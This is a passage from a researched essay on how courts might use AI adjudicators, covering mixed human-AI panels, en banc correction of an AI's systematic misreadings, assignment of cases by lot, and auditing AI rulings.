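The court could instead bring in the AI only when the two human judges disagree. With the same accuracies, the results match those of a full vote under sealed ballots, because two judges who agree already form a majority. The AI's vote also cannot influence the judges, since they vote first. But the AI then openly decides the closest cases, nearly a third of the total, and the losing party knows that one of the two human judges agreed with her.

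*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reverses the roles. A human and an AI decide separately, and their decision stands if they agree. If they don't, a second human breaks the tie. This again gives the same outcome as a three-member vote, but the second human is needed in only 26% of cases. For every 100 cases, the court would need 126 human decisions instead of 200, and every result would have the support of at least one human.

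Berger and colleagues tested the method on six existing sets of decisions, including predictions of whether defendants would be rearrested. It was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority of three humans and needed 28–44% fewer human decisions. It works best when the AI is about as accurate as the humans and makes different mistakes. If the AI is much better, following the AI alone is more accurate, and if everyone makes the same mistakes, the second human can correct little.

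For a court, this is probably the best way to give an AI a vote, because it leaves the hard cases to a human and takes the least of the judges' time. The first judge must decide before seeing the AI's answer, and the tie-breaker shouldn't be told which position was the AI's. She would still know that the case was disputed, which is a reason to read it carefully.

### An advisory opinion

When an AI only advises a panel of three humans, their control over the decision depends on when they read the advice. If they read it before voting, and each human who would have disagreed adopts it half the time, a majority would reject wrong advice in only 35% of cases. Without the advice, a majority would have decided about 90% of those cases correctly. In cases the AI gets wrong, it could therefore cause more wrong results as an adviser than as a voting member whose ballot was sealed.

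The panel's overall accuracy would still rise, from 89.6% to 91%, because this AI is right more often than the judges. A court that cared only about overall accuracy might welcome the AI's influence. If a court wants the judges to decide, it can record their votes before they read the AI's opinion, then let them change their votes with a short explanation. The court could then count how often the AI changed a result, which it couldn't learn from the final votes alone.

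### A compulsory dissent

A court could also require the AI to argue against whatever the human judges had provisionally decided. The judges would keep complete control, and they would have no machine vote to copy, because the dissent comes after their vote and doesn't express the AI's own conclusion. This would ensure that the case for the losing side is always made, even when three busy judges agree at once.

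If three judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority reaches the right result in 896 of 1,000 cases, so a dissent written in every case would argue for the wrong result about nine times in ten. Suppose the dissent changes the result in 30% of the 104 wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones. It would correct 31 decisions and spoil 45. Carro and colleagues found a small gain when they assigned AIs to opposite sides, which gives little reason to expect judges to be much better than this at telling good dissents from bad ones. Judges would also soon skim a dissent that came with every case, because it would no longer serve as a warning.

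A better rule would have the AI decide each case in secret and write a dissent only when it disagreed with the judges. If the AI is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent of theirs, it would dissent in about 183 of the 1,000 cases and be right in about half of them. At the same rates of persuasion, the dissents would correct 28 wrong decisions and make four or five correct ones wrong. Correlated errors would reduce the benefit, because the AI would not dissent in many of the cases the judges got wrong.

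## What could a hearing by the full court add?

A mixed panel can correct an AI's mistake for the litigant before it, but its vote doesn't help the next person whose case depends on the same point. If one AI decides most of a court's cases, that person will probably get the same wrong answer. Appeal courts can already settle a point for everyone at once through a full-court (en banc) hearing, like the one that ended Richard Hunstein's lawsuit over a debt-collection letter. Nobody appears to have published a scheme for using such hearings to review an AI adjudicator, so the argument for doing so has to rely on how they work among human judges.

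### How American appeal courts rehear a case

A party that loses before a panel usually has 14 days to ask for a full-court hearing, or 45 days in a civil case if the federal government is a party. Under the rules that the U.S. Supreme Court sent to Congress in 2024, the petition can be up to 3,900 words long and must begin by stating at least one of four grounds. These are that the panel's decision conflicts with an earlier decision of the same court, of the Supreme Court or of another federal appeals court, or that the case raises a question of exceptional importance. The other side may respond only if the court asks it to.

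The court doesn't have to vote unless one of its judges calls for it. A majority of the active judges who are not disqualified must then agree to rehear the case. They can also order a rehearing without a petition, and the call for one often comes from a judge outside the panel who disliked its ruling.

A plain mistake is not on the list of grounds for a full-court hearing. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Randy Kozel on the Law of En Banc Review* asks whether some panel decisions are "wrong, but not en-banc-worthy". Kozel, a law professor at Notre Dame, takes up that question in a paper that leaves most of the work to three-judge panels. In practice, many wrong decisions must go without a full-court hearing. U.S. Courts' *Table B-10* shows that the regional appeals courts decided 24,318 appeals on the merits in the year to September 30, 2025, but only 42 of them en banc, about one in 580. Litigants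 filed 2,959 petitions that year, down from 4,652 in 2010, according to U.S. Courts' *Table 2.7*. The Ninth Circuit, the largest court, received 730 petitions, held 30 votes and granted 11 hearings.

### Eleven judges out of 29

The Ninth Circuit has 29 judgeships, so it hears en banc cases with a smaller bench. Under the version of its rules that the Ninth Circuit (2024) published for comment, the chief judge always sits and a clerk draws ten more judges by lot while at least one judge watches. The order granting a hearing sets aside the panel's opinion, and the court doesn't tell the parties how the vote went. The Ninth Circuit's *Status of Pending En Banc Cases* (2026) lists the eleven judges assigned to a photographer's copyright suit against the tattoo artist Kat Von D, who had copied his portrait of Miles Davis onto a friend's arm.

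A hearing by eleven judges takes less of the court's time than one by all 29, but the eleven may not represent the whole court. Suppose the 29 judges divide 16 to 13 on a question, and the chief judge is one of the 16. The side with 13 would hold a majority of the eleven seats about a quarter of the time. Before a hearing on California's background checks for ammunition buyers, law professor Arthur Hellman thought the result would probably depend on which judges were drawn, according to the Daily Journal's *9th Circuit to revisit ammo background check law*.

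### Seventeen judges in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against 46 countries, also has an enlarged bench, the 17-judge Grand Chamber. Seven judges normally decide a case that raises a new question, and the losing side then has three months to ask for a Grand Chamber hearing. Five judges screen the requests and accept only cases that raise a serious question about the human rights convention or a serious issue of general importance. Screening by five judges takes much less time than polling the whole court.

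The Grand Chamber has also dealt with one error repeated thousands of times. After the Second World War, Poland's eastern border moved west, and Poland promised compensation to people who had left property on the far side. It paid many of them little or nothing. In *Broniowski v. Poland* (2004), the Grand Chamber ruled for one claimant, blamed Polish law and practice, and told Poland to fix the problem for all of the nearly 80,000 people in his position. The court put similar complaints on hold in the meantime. Poland passed a new compensation law in 2005. Lawyers call this kind of ruling a pilot judgment. It is a good model for correcting an AI, although this one worked only because Poland's parliament acted on it.

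### Correcting mistakes or counting votes?

If a question has a right answer, a larger bench should in theory be more likely to reach it. For example, if each judge is right 80% of the time and they err independently, the majority on a bench of eleven is right 98.8% of the time. But a disputed point of law may have no right answer, and the panel's only "error" may be that most of its colleagues disagree with it.

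*Signaling and Counter-Signaling in the Judicial Hierarchy* (Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec, 2015) examines how full courts choose which cases to rehear. A full court can't tell whether a panel has made a mistake without spending time on the case, so it relies on panel members to signal a problem by dissenting. The data covered 5,589 panel decisions between 1986 and 2002, including 792 that the full court agreed to rehear. The chance of a rehearing was 17% when the dissenter's politics were very close to the majority's and 3% when they were far apart. A moderate liberal who dissents from a liberal ruling probably thinks that something is badly wrong, whereas a conservative may dissent over something small.

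The panel's politics also mattered. A dissent of this kind raised the chance of a rehearing by about 46 percentage points when the panel was ideologically far from the full court, but by only three when it was close. Among the unanimous decisions that full courts reheard, those from the most distant panels were 30 percentage points more likely to be reversed than those from the closest. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Ten Years of En Banc Decisions* likewise found that the party of the presidents who appointed a panel's judges helps predict whether the Sixth Circuit will rehear the panel's decision.

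These results fit both explanations. Beim and colleagues count as errors both a panel's technical mistakes and its departures from what the full court prefers. A well-reasoned liberal ruling in a conservative court can therefore look the same in the data as a technical mistake.

Devins and Larsen (2021), in *Weaponizing En Banc*, looked directly for party loyalty in six decades of full-court decisions. They called a decision partisan if the judges split almost entirely by party, or if a court dominated by one party's appointees reversed a panel of the other party's appointees. They found that full courts mostly resisted partisan behavior through 2017, but that it surged in 2018–2020. Almost 35% of decisions in those years were partisan, compared with an earlier peak of 25% in the late 1980s, according to ABA Journal's *Study finds 'Trump-era uptick' in partisan voting by en banc courts*.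 Even in 2018–2020, about two-thirds of decisions were not partisan by this definition, and judges can split along party lines because they honestly read the law differently.

A full-court ruling is therefore better evidence of what the court as a whole thinks than of what is correct. That is enough for many legal questions, such as when a deposit is due, because landlords and tenants need one answer and the full court has the authority to give it.

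### One misread rule and 3,000 tenants

Suppose an AI decides 100,000 small claims a year for a whole state. Under state law, a landlord who keeps a deposit for more than 30 days after the tenant moves out must return all of it. The AI wrongly counts the 30 days from the day the tenant sends her new address. The error changes the outcome in 3% of the cases, so each year 3,000 tenants lose $1,200 each that they should have won, or $3.6 million in total.

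Three of the four grounds for an en banc hearing are conflicts between decisions. There is no conflict here because the AI has decided the point the same way 3,000 times.

Ordinary appeals would help some of the tenants. If a tenth of them appealed, judges would spend 600 hours on 300 appeals, at two hours each. If the judges corrected 80% of those rulings, 240 tenants would get their money, but the other 2,760 would not, and the AI would keep making the same mistake. If eleven judges instead each spent a full 40-hour week on one of the appeals, that would take 440 hours, and their ruling could help all 3,000 tenants and everyone who came after them.

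The eleven judges could rule wrongly, which would leave all 3,000 tenants without their money and give the mistake the court's full authority. If they erred independently, the chance of a wrong ruling would be only 1.2%. But they would all read the same statute and the same briefs, so the true risk is higher. If their errors were as closely related as Kohli found among language models, eleven votes would provide little more information than two independent ones. The legislature could at least learn from a published ruling what it would need to change.

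### Putting the ruling into the AI

A full-court ruling binds trial judges, who read it and apply it to their own cases. An AI will follow it only if somebody changes the system, and a 40-page opinion with two dissents is a poor instruction. The judges should write a short version themselves, because leaving the wording to the supplier would let an engineer decide what the ruling meant. They could write, for example, "Count the 30 days from the day the tenant returns the keys, whether or not she has given a new address."

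The court would then have to choose where to put the correction.

- The AI's standing instructions are the easiest place. Anyone can read the change, and the court can undo it in an afternoon. But a model may overlook one instruction among hundreds.
- The court could add the ruling to a library that the AI searches in each case. This suits a large body of law, but it fails whenever the search misses the ruling.
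- The supplier could retrain the model on corrected examples. This may make the new reading more reliable, but nobody can read the change, and it may affect how the model decides other cases.
- Ordinary software could calculate the deadline and give it to the AI as a fixed fact. This is the safest choice for counting days, although it wouldn't help with a question such as whether the loss of hot water is a serious defect.

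Before the corrected system decides real cases, judges should test it on deposit disputes whose answers they have already agreed on. Some could be old cases and others invented to be difficult, such as one in which the tenant left her keys with a neighbor. If the AI decides 300 of these without a mistake, the court can be about 95% confident that the AI's error rate on similar cases is below 1% (a rule of thumb that divides three by the number of tests). An error rate of 1% would still allow up to 30 wrong rulings a year.

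The court also needs to know whether the correction has changed anything else. It could run 1,000 old cases unrelated to deposits through both the old and new systems and compare the results. It should run the old system twice, because some outcomes change by chance, as they did when Posner and Saran repeated their war-crimes appeal. The court should repeat all these tests whenever the supplier updates the model.

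### Reopening the old cases

The corrected system would protect future tenants, but the first 3,000 would still have lost money. The court could find them by running all 100,000 files through the corrected system and having people check the cases in which the result changed. This would work better than searching the AI's old rulings for references to deposits, because the stated reasons may not show what decided a case.

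The harder problem is that courts normally leave a final judgment alone even if a later ruling shows it was wrong, because people need to know when a dispute is over. The legislature would probably have to pass a law allowing the court to reopen these cases.

The U.S. Social Security Administration has a limited version of such a rule. When a federal appeals court interprets the benefits law differently from the agency, the agency may publish an "acquiescence ruling" that tells its staff how to apply the court's interpretation in that region. If the agency decided someone's claim after the court's decision but before publishing this ruling, it will look at the claim again only if the person asks. The rule doesn't cover claims decided before the court's decision. Under a similar rule, if only a tenth of the 3,000 tenants asked, the other 2,700 would lose about $3.2 million in total.

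The court should therefore reopen the cases itself. It could write to each landlord, explain the mistake and give him a month to show that his case was different. Some landlords will reasonably feel cheated, because they kept the money only after a court told them they could. The state could pay the tenants instead, since its own system made the mistake.

### What should set off a full hearing?

Because the AI doesn't disagree with itself, the court has to look for disagreement elsewhere, such as with a second AI that checks every ruling. Occasional disagreements across many different rules might be chance, but 250 a month about deposits would point to a misreading.

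Reversals by human judges are another signal. At the rates above, the judges would reverse about 20 of the AI's deposit rulings a month. Since several judges would share the appeals, someone has to record which rule each reversal concerned. The court could then hold a vote whenever, for example, ten reversals in a month involved the same rule.

The findings of Beim and colleagues suggest that some reversals should count for more than others. Another reversal by a judge who overturns the AI every week gives her colleagues little information, but they should pay attention when a judge who almost always agrees with it suddenly objects to three deposit rulings.

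The judges should also be able to call for a hearing themselves. American appeal courts require a majority, but a lower threshold makes sense for an AI's rulings, because no colleague sat with the AI who could have dissented. If any three of the eleven judges could force a hearing, they could get a serious concern heard without finding six votes, while no judge could force a hearing alone over a personal preoccupation. A small group could abuse this power, so the court might limit how often each judge could use it.

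Courts should consider how many people are affected when deciding which requests to take up first. Daily Journal's *Inside the Ninth Circuit's en banc process* explains that judges there are more likely to rehear a case when the panel's opinion is broad enough to affect many future appeals. Those judges have to guess how many appeals it will affect, but a court with an AI adjudicator could count the cases decided under the rule last year.

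### A year is a long time to wait

Full-court hearings are slow. *Too many en bancs?* (2025) quotes Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson III of the Fourth Circuit, who complained of "the often year-long proceeding" and argued that his court should hold fewer of them. Disagreement adds time, and a bench of eleven has more potential dissenters than a panel of three. Larsen and Devins (2026), in *The Judicial Voice on the Courts of Appeals*, found that three-judge panels took a median of 95 days when nobody wrote separately and 154 days when somebody dissented.

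If a hearing on the deposit rule took a year, the AI would wrong another 3,000 tenants. The court should therefore stop the AI from deciding deposit cases as soon as it agrees to the hearing. About 250 of these cases arrive each month, and human judges could decide them in 125 hours a month at half an hour each. The court could also put the cases on hold, as the court in Strasbourg did with the Polish complaints, but some tenants need their old deposit to pay for a new apartment.

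A quicker procedure already exists for easy cases. Roughly half of the federal appeals courts let a three-judge panel overturn a precedent without a hearing if the full court approves. *Strategic Anticipation and En Banc Oversight Procedures in the U.S. Courts* found evidence that this "informal en banc" makes panels' decisions depend less on ideology, apparently because panels expect their colleagues to overrule them. That benefit may not carry over to an AI, which has no reputation to protect, but the procedure would still save time. Three judges could draft the correction to the deposit rule and send it to the others, and the full court would hold a hearing only if enough of them objected.

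### Politics on a large bench

Control of the full court would matter more if its rulings became direct instructions to an AI, because there would be no human judges in between who might read a new precedent narrowly. Presidents and governors would have a stronger reason to appoint loyal judges, and the AI's instructions could change whenever the court's majority did.

Drawing the bench by lot makes it harder for either party to plan such a change, but the view of a minority of the court will sometimes win. *En Banc Revisited* (Abramowicz, 2000) proposed having visiting judges from other courts make en banc decisions. Visitors would have less interest in local feuds, though they might know less about local landlords.

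Another option is to require eight votes out of eleven. This would be a mistake the first time a question came up, because four judges could preserve a reading that the AI had happened to adopt and no judge had ever chosen. A larger majority makes more sense for overturning an earlier full-court ruling, since judges debated that ruling and the law should not change back and forth with each appointment.

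Publicity can also make the politics worse. When a court refuses to rehear a case, judges who disagree sometimes publish a dissent. Larsen and Devins found that 84% of these dissents between 2014 and 2024 came from judges who had not sat on the panel. They want courts to abolish the practice because the dissents are written for an outside audience. When an AI decides cases, however, a judge's objection might be the only public sign that the AI was misreading a rule. A short notice naming the rule and the number of cases affected, without the judge's argument, would be a sensible compromise.

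### Agencies and platforms that choose a few cases

Some bodies already issue binding rulings on a few cases chosen from a very large number. U.S. immigration judges decide hundreds of thousands of cases a year. The Board of Immigration Appeals, which hears appeals from them, publishes a small number of its decisions as precedents that immigration judges across the country must follow. *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* (Gelbach and Marcus, 2018) describes how federal courts instead review decisions by officials of this kind case by case, thousands of times a year. The board's method reaches far more people for the same effort. But the U.S. attorney general, a political appointee, can take over any of the board's cases and replace the precedent, so a new administration can change the rule for everyone without waiting for judges to retire.

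The closest existing example with an AI comes from social media. Meta's Oversight Board, which the company created and funds through a trust, receives hundreds of thousands of appeals a year about posts on Facebook and Instagram and decides a few dozen. In October 2020, Instagram's software deleted a Brazilian woman's post about the symptoms of breast cancer because it showed nipples, although the company's rules allowed such pictures for health education. The company restored the post after the board chose the case, but the board still ruled on it in January 2021 and recommended that the company improve its software. Meta later changed the software to send more such posts to human reviewers instead of deleting them.

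The board's ruling bound Meta only on that one post. Meta promises to apply a ruling to identical posts in a similar context where it considers this technically and operationally feasible, and it may reject the board's wider recommendations. It fixed the software voluntarily. A court that rents its AI from a supplier would be in the same position as the board unless the contract let the judges change the AI's instructions, run their own tests and switch the system off for one kind of case.

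## Should cases be assigned by lot or by subject?

A full court can correct an AI's misreading only after a judge notices it, which depends partly on who reads which rulings. Courts assign cases by lot or by subject, and the debate over which is better is usually about fairness and expertise. When an AI decides cases, a court can also use lots to choose the human who reviews the AI, to compare the AI with human judges, and to select rulings for a second review.

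### What a lot protects

Assigning cases by lot prevents the parties from choosing a sympathetic judge and the head of a court from steering an awkward case away from an independent-minded colleague.

Assignment by lot also gives every litigant the same chance of getting a strict judge. Suppose five judges in a housing court evict tenants in 80% of contested cases and the other five do so in 50%. The average tenant would face a 65% risk of eviction if cases were assigned by lot, compared with 80% if landlords could choose the judge.

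Assigning cases by lot does not reduce the differences in how judges decide. Laqueur and Copus (2020) point out in *Machines Finding Injustice* that people may spend longer in prison or face deportation because they got the wrong judge at the wrong time. But assignment by lot makes the differences between judges measurable, because it gives every judge a similar mix of cases, as nearly random assignment did in Angelova and colleagues' study of bail judges.

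### The American policy and the courts that ignore it

The Judicial Conference, the federal judiciary's policy-making body, issued the 2024 policy of assigning cases by lot across a whole district. U.S. Courts traces the policy to a 2021 letter in which two senators complained that patent cases were being concentrated in divisions with a single judge. The public debate grew when opponents of federal policies began filing in such divisions to seek nationwide orders.

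The policy applies only to suits over enforcing a law statewide or nationwide. A local judge has some value in a local dispute, but much less when the ruling will apply that widely.

*Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in the District Courts* (Van Tatenhove, 2024) sets out how courts might do this. One suggestion covers plaintiffs who file a modest suit, see which judge gets it, and then amend it to ask for a nationwide order. If the amendment comes within 30 days, or before the case has made much progress, the judge should return the case for a new draw. But the policy uses the word "should", and the guidance does not change each court's legal power to divide its own work.

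The Northern District of Texas used that freedom to decline random assignment. Its chief judge said the district was too large and that random assignment would cause logistical problems, according to KERA News (2024). At the time, every case filed in its Amarillo division went to the same judge. A *New York Times* reporter explains in KERA News' *Fort Worth-based Chief Judge Reed O'Connor can heavily influence some federal policy* (2026) that the district still assigns cases by division.

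Daniel and Alex Klerman studied lawsuits over immigration policy under Presidents Biden and Trump. According to their abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Klerman & Klerman on Forum Shopping and Judge Shopping* (2026), liberal and conservative plaintiffs both looked for favorable courts, but only conservatives looked for particular judges. The limited evidence so far suggests that the 2024 policy has not curbed either practice. The Klermans recommend assigning cases of national importance by nationwide lot. A Senate Republican has introduced a narrower bill, but court observers in Law360's *GOP Bill To Curb Judge Shopping May Have Limited Effect* doubt that it would change much.

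Assignment by lot therefore protects litigants only if it covers every court they might choose. The same would be true of AI adjudicators. In the disputes from the cryptocurrency exchange Lemon, companies won 86% of cases under one version of Claude and 95% under the next. If neighboring counties used different versions, debt buyers would soon learn where to file. A state could prevent this by using one model everywhere, but that would spread the model's mistakes to every county. It could instead draw lots among several models for each case. With three models, a misreading by one would affect about a third of the cases, and the conflicting rulings would help expose it.

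### Germany's lawful judge

Germany relies mainly on fixed rules to stop anyone from choosing the judge for a case. Article 101 of its constitution forbids taking a case away from the "lawful judge", the judge whom general rules had identified before the case arrived.

Before each year begins, a committee of judges at each court writes a plan for assigning cases. The plan might give all building disputes to one group of judges and divide the rest by the first letter of the defendant's name. The committee can change the plan during the year only for reasons such as illness or overload. In 1997 the Federal Constitutional Court extended the principle to panels that have more members than a case needs, so a written rule must settle in advance which members will sit.

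The same article allows courts for special subjects if a statute creates them, and Germany has separate courts for labor, tax and social security disputes. A German litigant can therefore have a specialist judge, as long as nobody picked that judge for the particular case.

This principle would probably rule out software that learns from past cases and picks a judge for each new one, because nobody could write down beforehand whom it would pick. But a court could easily write a plan that names the judges who review an AI's rulings on rental deposits. One weakness of a fixed plan is that people can predict it. If cases rotate among three judges in order of arrival, a company that files hundreds of claims can try to time the important ones to get the judge it prefers. Assigning cases by lot prevents this.

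### What a specialist gains

A judge who hears evictions every day knows the statute, the usual defenses and the forms that landlords tend to get wrong. Suppose a court has 1,000 hard cases a year, and its experienced judges decide 90% of them correctly while its newer judges decide 80% correctly. If the court assigns these cases by lot, half to each group, it makes 150 mistakes. If the experienced judges take them all, it makes 100. The newer judges then take more of the easy cases, which does no harm if they decide those as well as the experienced judges do.

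The gain comes with a risk that litigants will seek out the specialist judge. Alan Albright, a federal judge in the Western District of Texas, presided over 77% of that district's patent cases in 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *Patent Cases Clog Texas Federal Court as Certainty Search Shifts* (2026). When the court tried to spread the cases out, plaintiffs moved to another federal court in Texas. Specialists also hear from the same lawyers regularly and may come to share their assumptions. Since 1995, the Judicial Conference has wanted federal district judges to remain generalists.

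### Chinese courts try lots and machine learning

The best evidence on the drawbacks of assigning cases by lot comes from China. Until about 2014, a senior judge or a member of staff usually decided which judge got a case. They could match a difficult case to an able colleague, but they could also do a friend a favor. The Supreme People's Court then pushed courts to automate the choice. Some provinces bought systems that draw a judge by lot, for example from those with the lightest caseload. Others bought systems that use machine learning to match judges to cases, based on past results.

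Zuo (2025), in the preliminary draft *Algorithm as Manager*, used 66 million published case documents to measure outcomes in 26 provinces. Eight of them began assigning cases by lot, and 18 began using machine learning. Zuo used government purchasing contracts to determine when each province switched.

The method compares provinces that had switched with provinces that hadn't switched yet. Suppose appeals rose by eight a quarter in the first group and by two in the second. The estimated effect would be six, assuming both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Zuo argues they would have, because the timing of the switch depended on budgets, purchasing procedures and provincial leaders' preferences. The lot provinces and the machine-learning provinces each had their own comparison group, so the study doesn't compare the two systems directly.

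Zuo scored each case's complexity from facts known before assignment, such as the number of parties and the money at stake. Under the old system, experienced judges got slightly more of the complex cases. Assignment by lot ended this pattern, while machine learning only weakened it, probably because the software had learned from the old assignments. The software also gave more of the complex cases to women, which the human assigners had not done.

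The table shows the estimated effects. Zuo's performance score combines the number of cases decided, the share that losers did not appeal, and the share that higher courts did not reverse. The effort score reflects the length of rulings and the legal provisions they contain. Both scores are in standard deviations, and the other figures are per court division per quarter.

| Outcome | Switch to a lot | Switch to machine learning |
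|---|---|---|
| Performance score | −0.054 | No significant change |
| Effort score | −0.114 | No significant change |
| Cases decided | No significant change | No significant change |
| Appeals | About 6 more | No significant change |
| Reversals | No significant change | No significant change |

When cases were assigned by lot, rulings became about 47 characters (roughly 9%) shorter and cited slightly fewer legal provisions. The drop in effort was immediate but then faded, perhaps because judges were getting used to unfamiliar cases. The estimated drop was also smaller, about 0.04, when Zuo added further controls. The drop in performance began in the third quarter and persisted.

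These drawbacks are small and may not include any loss of accuracy. Losers appealed more often, but higher courts did not reverse significantly more rulings. People might have appealed more because a less experienced judge wrote a thin explanation, or because the reforms gave them more faith in the higher court. Only eight provinces used lots, so one unusual province could also account for much of the result.

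The study also does not show whether favoritism declined, though reducing it was the reason for the reform. A court might accept six more appeals a quarter if the reform ended favoritism. The machine-learning systems avoided this increase by partly copying the old assignments, but they could have copied past favoritism too.

### Subject first, then a lot

Chinese courts always sent a case first to a civil, criminal or other division according to its subject, and then drew lots among the judges there. Assigning cases by subject and then by lot also suits appeals from an AI's decisions.

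If an AI misreads the rule on rental deposits and 30 tenants appeal, assigning the cases by lot among all ten judges would give each judge about three, too few to show a pattern. One housing specialist who hears all 30 will probably see the pattern, but if she shares the AI's misreading, all 30 tenants will lose and no colleague will know. Assigning the cases by lot among three housing judges would give each about ten. If only one of them shares the misreading, the other two will still reverse about 20 rulings, and the conflicting decisions will be hard to miss.

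### Choosing the human reviewer

Drawing lots is also a good way to choose the person who approves an AI's drafts. The American Arbitration Association's AI picks its own human reviewer, and the parties can't rule out that it favors people who rarely change its drafts. A supplier making the choice would be tempted to favor the same people, and so would a court manager who wanted cases finished quickly. The association could have the AI list qualified arbitrators who are available and then draw one by lot.

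Random assignment would also let a court compare its reviewers. Suppose each gets 500 drafts by lot, and one changes 10 while another changes 60. The drafts were similar, so the difference must lie mainly with the reviewers. The court still wouldn't know which of them was right, but it would know whose files to reread. If reviewers picked their own drafts, the one who changed 60 might simply have taken harder ones.

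### Sending some cases to a human and some to the AI

A court that wants to know whether an AI decides better than its judges could assign each new case to one or the other by lot. If the AI errs in 5% of cases and the judges in 7%, the court would need about 2,200 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Experts would also have to grade all 4,400 rulings without knowing whether a judge or the AI had written them.

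A court can compare accuracy more cheaply without assigning cases by lot. The judges decide 2,200 cases as usual, and the AI decides the same files without its decisions taking effect, so every litigant still gets a human decision. If their errors are independent, the judges and the AI will disagree in about 250 cases. Experts need to read only those, because a case that both got right or both got wrong doesn't change the difference between their error counts.

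A court should therefore start with this background test, but the test can't show how people respond to real decisions. Losers might appeal an AI's rulings more often or be slower to pay, and lawyers might write differently for a machine. Only assigning real cases by lot can measure those effects reliably.

Assigning cases by lot treats people differently by chance, and a tenant whose case goes to the AI may feel that the court has used her for research. American courts are wary of chance for a related reason. *Random Sampling of and in Adjudications* (Abramowicz, 2025) recounts how the Supreme Court rejected a plan to decide a large group's claims from a sample, which it mocked as "Trial by Formula". The justices wanted courts to consider the evidence in each person's case.

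Abramowicz also discusses a more drastic idea from Rosenberg and Shavell. A coin toss would immediately end half of all lawsuits, and successful plaintiffs in the other half would receive double damages. Wrongdoers would pay the same damages on average and litigation would cost half as much, but many injured people would get nothing. Assigning cases by lot to an AI or a judge is much milder, since everyone gets a decision based on their own evidence. Litigants already get a strict or lenient judge by chance, but all of those judges have the right to decide cases, and an AI may not have that right.

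Consent removes much of the difficulty. Abramowicz suggests that plaintiffs could agree in advance to pool their claims, so that a plaintiff whose case ended with the coin toss would still receive a share. In an experiment with AI adjudication, both parties could agree to have their case assigned by lot in return for a faster ruling. But the volunteers would be unusual, like those in Lat's proposed pilot, so the results might not hold for other people.

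Many defendants could not give real consent to assignment by lot. *The New Due Process* (Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer, 2026) reports that in most American civil cases, an institution such as a debt buyer, a corporate landlord or a government agency faces an individual without a lawyer. A debtor who never answers the lawsuit cannot agree to anything, and if a court treated silence as consent, it would enroll the people least able to object.

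The other answer is to use the lot only where the stakes are low. Abramowicz thinks courts might at best accept a coin toss for small claims under consumer contracts. A court could limit its experiment to money claims under $500 and give anyone assigned to the AI a free appeal to a judge. It should exclude evictions, because a family may have moved out before an error is corrected. Assignment by lot is also easier to defend while nobody knows whether the AI or the judge decides better, so the court should settle beforehand what result would end the experiment early.

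A court system could assign human or AI judges by lot to whole courthouses instead of individual litigants, so that neighbors with similar disputes get the same kind of judge. In Chile, the World Bank's research group DIME ran a randomized trial that gave court managers feedback comparing their performance with that of their peers, and productivity improved. Judges still decided the cases in that trial, however. Putting AI adjudicators in only some towns would raise the fairness problem again, because people with similar disputes would get different kinds of judges depending on their town.

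### How many rulings to audit

An audit sample needs no experiment on litigants, and the court should be able to correct any mistakes it finds.

Marcus and colleagues give a legal reason for courts to check decisions even when no one has complained. Under current American doctrine, a court generally satisfies due process by offering notice, a hearing and the chance to appeal. Millions of people can't use these opportunities, so they argue that courts should also have a constitutional duty to monitor and reduce their own errors. Their argument builds on a 1974 article by the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw about the "management side" of due process. If courts accepted that duty, an audit would be the most direct way to fulfill it.

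The number of files to read depends mainly on how precise the answer must be. The usual formula is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected error rate, d is the acceptable margin, and 1.96 is the value that makes the margin hold 95% of the time. If p is 5% and d is one percentage point, n is about 1,825. At half an hour each, that takes about 910 hours, or a little over half a year's work for one judge. A sample of 200 would give a margin of three points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 8%. To get within half a point, the court would have to read about 7,300 files.

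The formula doesn't include the total number of cases. A sample of 1,825 measures the error rate equally well whether the AI decides 100,000 cases a year or a million, so the share of cases that need auditing falls as the AI decides more. In a court with only 10,000 cases, about 1,550 would be enough, because the sample is a sizable part of the whole.

Rare faults need a different calculation. Suppose the AI goes wrong once in 1,000 cases because it ignores any page that somebody scanned upside down. The chance that a sample of n files contains at least one such case is

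1 − 0.999ⁿ

which reaches 95% at about 3,000 files. An auditor who found one would also have to recognize it as a fault and not put it down to chance.

A fault that affects one kind of case is easier to find if the court samples by subject. If deposit disputes make up 3% of the caseload, a random sample of 200 from all cases would contain about six of them. The court could instead draw 100 deposit cases, 100 evictions and so on, then weight the results to estimate the overall rate.

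Auditors also make mistakes, and a bigger sample doesn't correct for them. If auditors catch 80% of the wrong rulings and object to 5% of the right ones, an AI with a true error rate of 5% will appear to err in 8.75% of cases. The court can correct the figure if it knows the auditors' error rates, which it can estimate by giving them some cases with known answers. An audit also misleads if the AI can tell which cases people will check, so the court should draw the sample only after the AI has ruled.

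### A lot or a statistical flag?

A random sample misses most individual mistakes. To find them, Laqueur and Copus propose choosing cases for review with a statistical model that predicts how a court would usually decide. They would train the model on the court's past decisions but leave out facts that should make no difference, such as the judge's name and the time of day.

Suppose the model predicts that judges would grant asylum to an applicant 95% of the time. If the judge grants it, the ruling gets an error score of 0.05. If the judge refuses, the score is 0.95 and the case goes to the top of the review list. Laqueur and Copus treat a decision as an error if most of the court's judges would disagree with it, so the model can't find a mistake that most of them would also make. A human makes every final decision, which limits the harm from a bad prediction.

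To work on an AI adjudicator, this approach would need a model trained on human decisions. If the court trained it on the AI's own rulings, the 300 deposit cases the AI got wrong would look normal, because the AI decided them all the same way. But human decisions go out of date if humans stop deciding such cases, so the court would have to keep sending some to judges. Choosing them by lot is best, since judges who saw only unusual cases would give the model an unrepresentative sample.

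Rulings flagged by an AI can contain far more errors than rulings drawn by lot. In the imaginary small-claims court, the 875 rulings that a second AI flagged included 400 of the 500 errors. The same number drawn by lot would include about 44 errors.

But the flag can't show how many errors it has missed. To estimate that number, the court can also draw 500 files by lot from the 9,125 that were not flagged. About five would be wrong, which suggests that around 100 errors remain, though the true number could be from about 30 to 210. If the flag had the same error on the deposit rule as the AI, the sample would contain about 18 errors, about 16 of them concerning deposits. A court should use the flag to find errors and a smaller random sample to test the flag.

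### Fifteen years of second looks for veterans

The U.S. Board of Veterans' Appeals hears veterans' appeals, mostly over disability benefits. For nearly 15 years, it drew 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions by lot and gave them to a team of staff attorneys. If the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before the decision went out.

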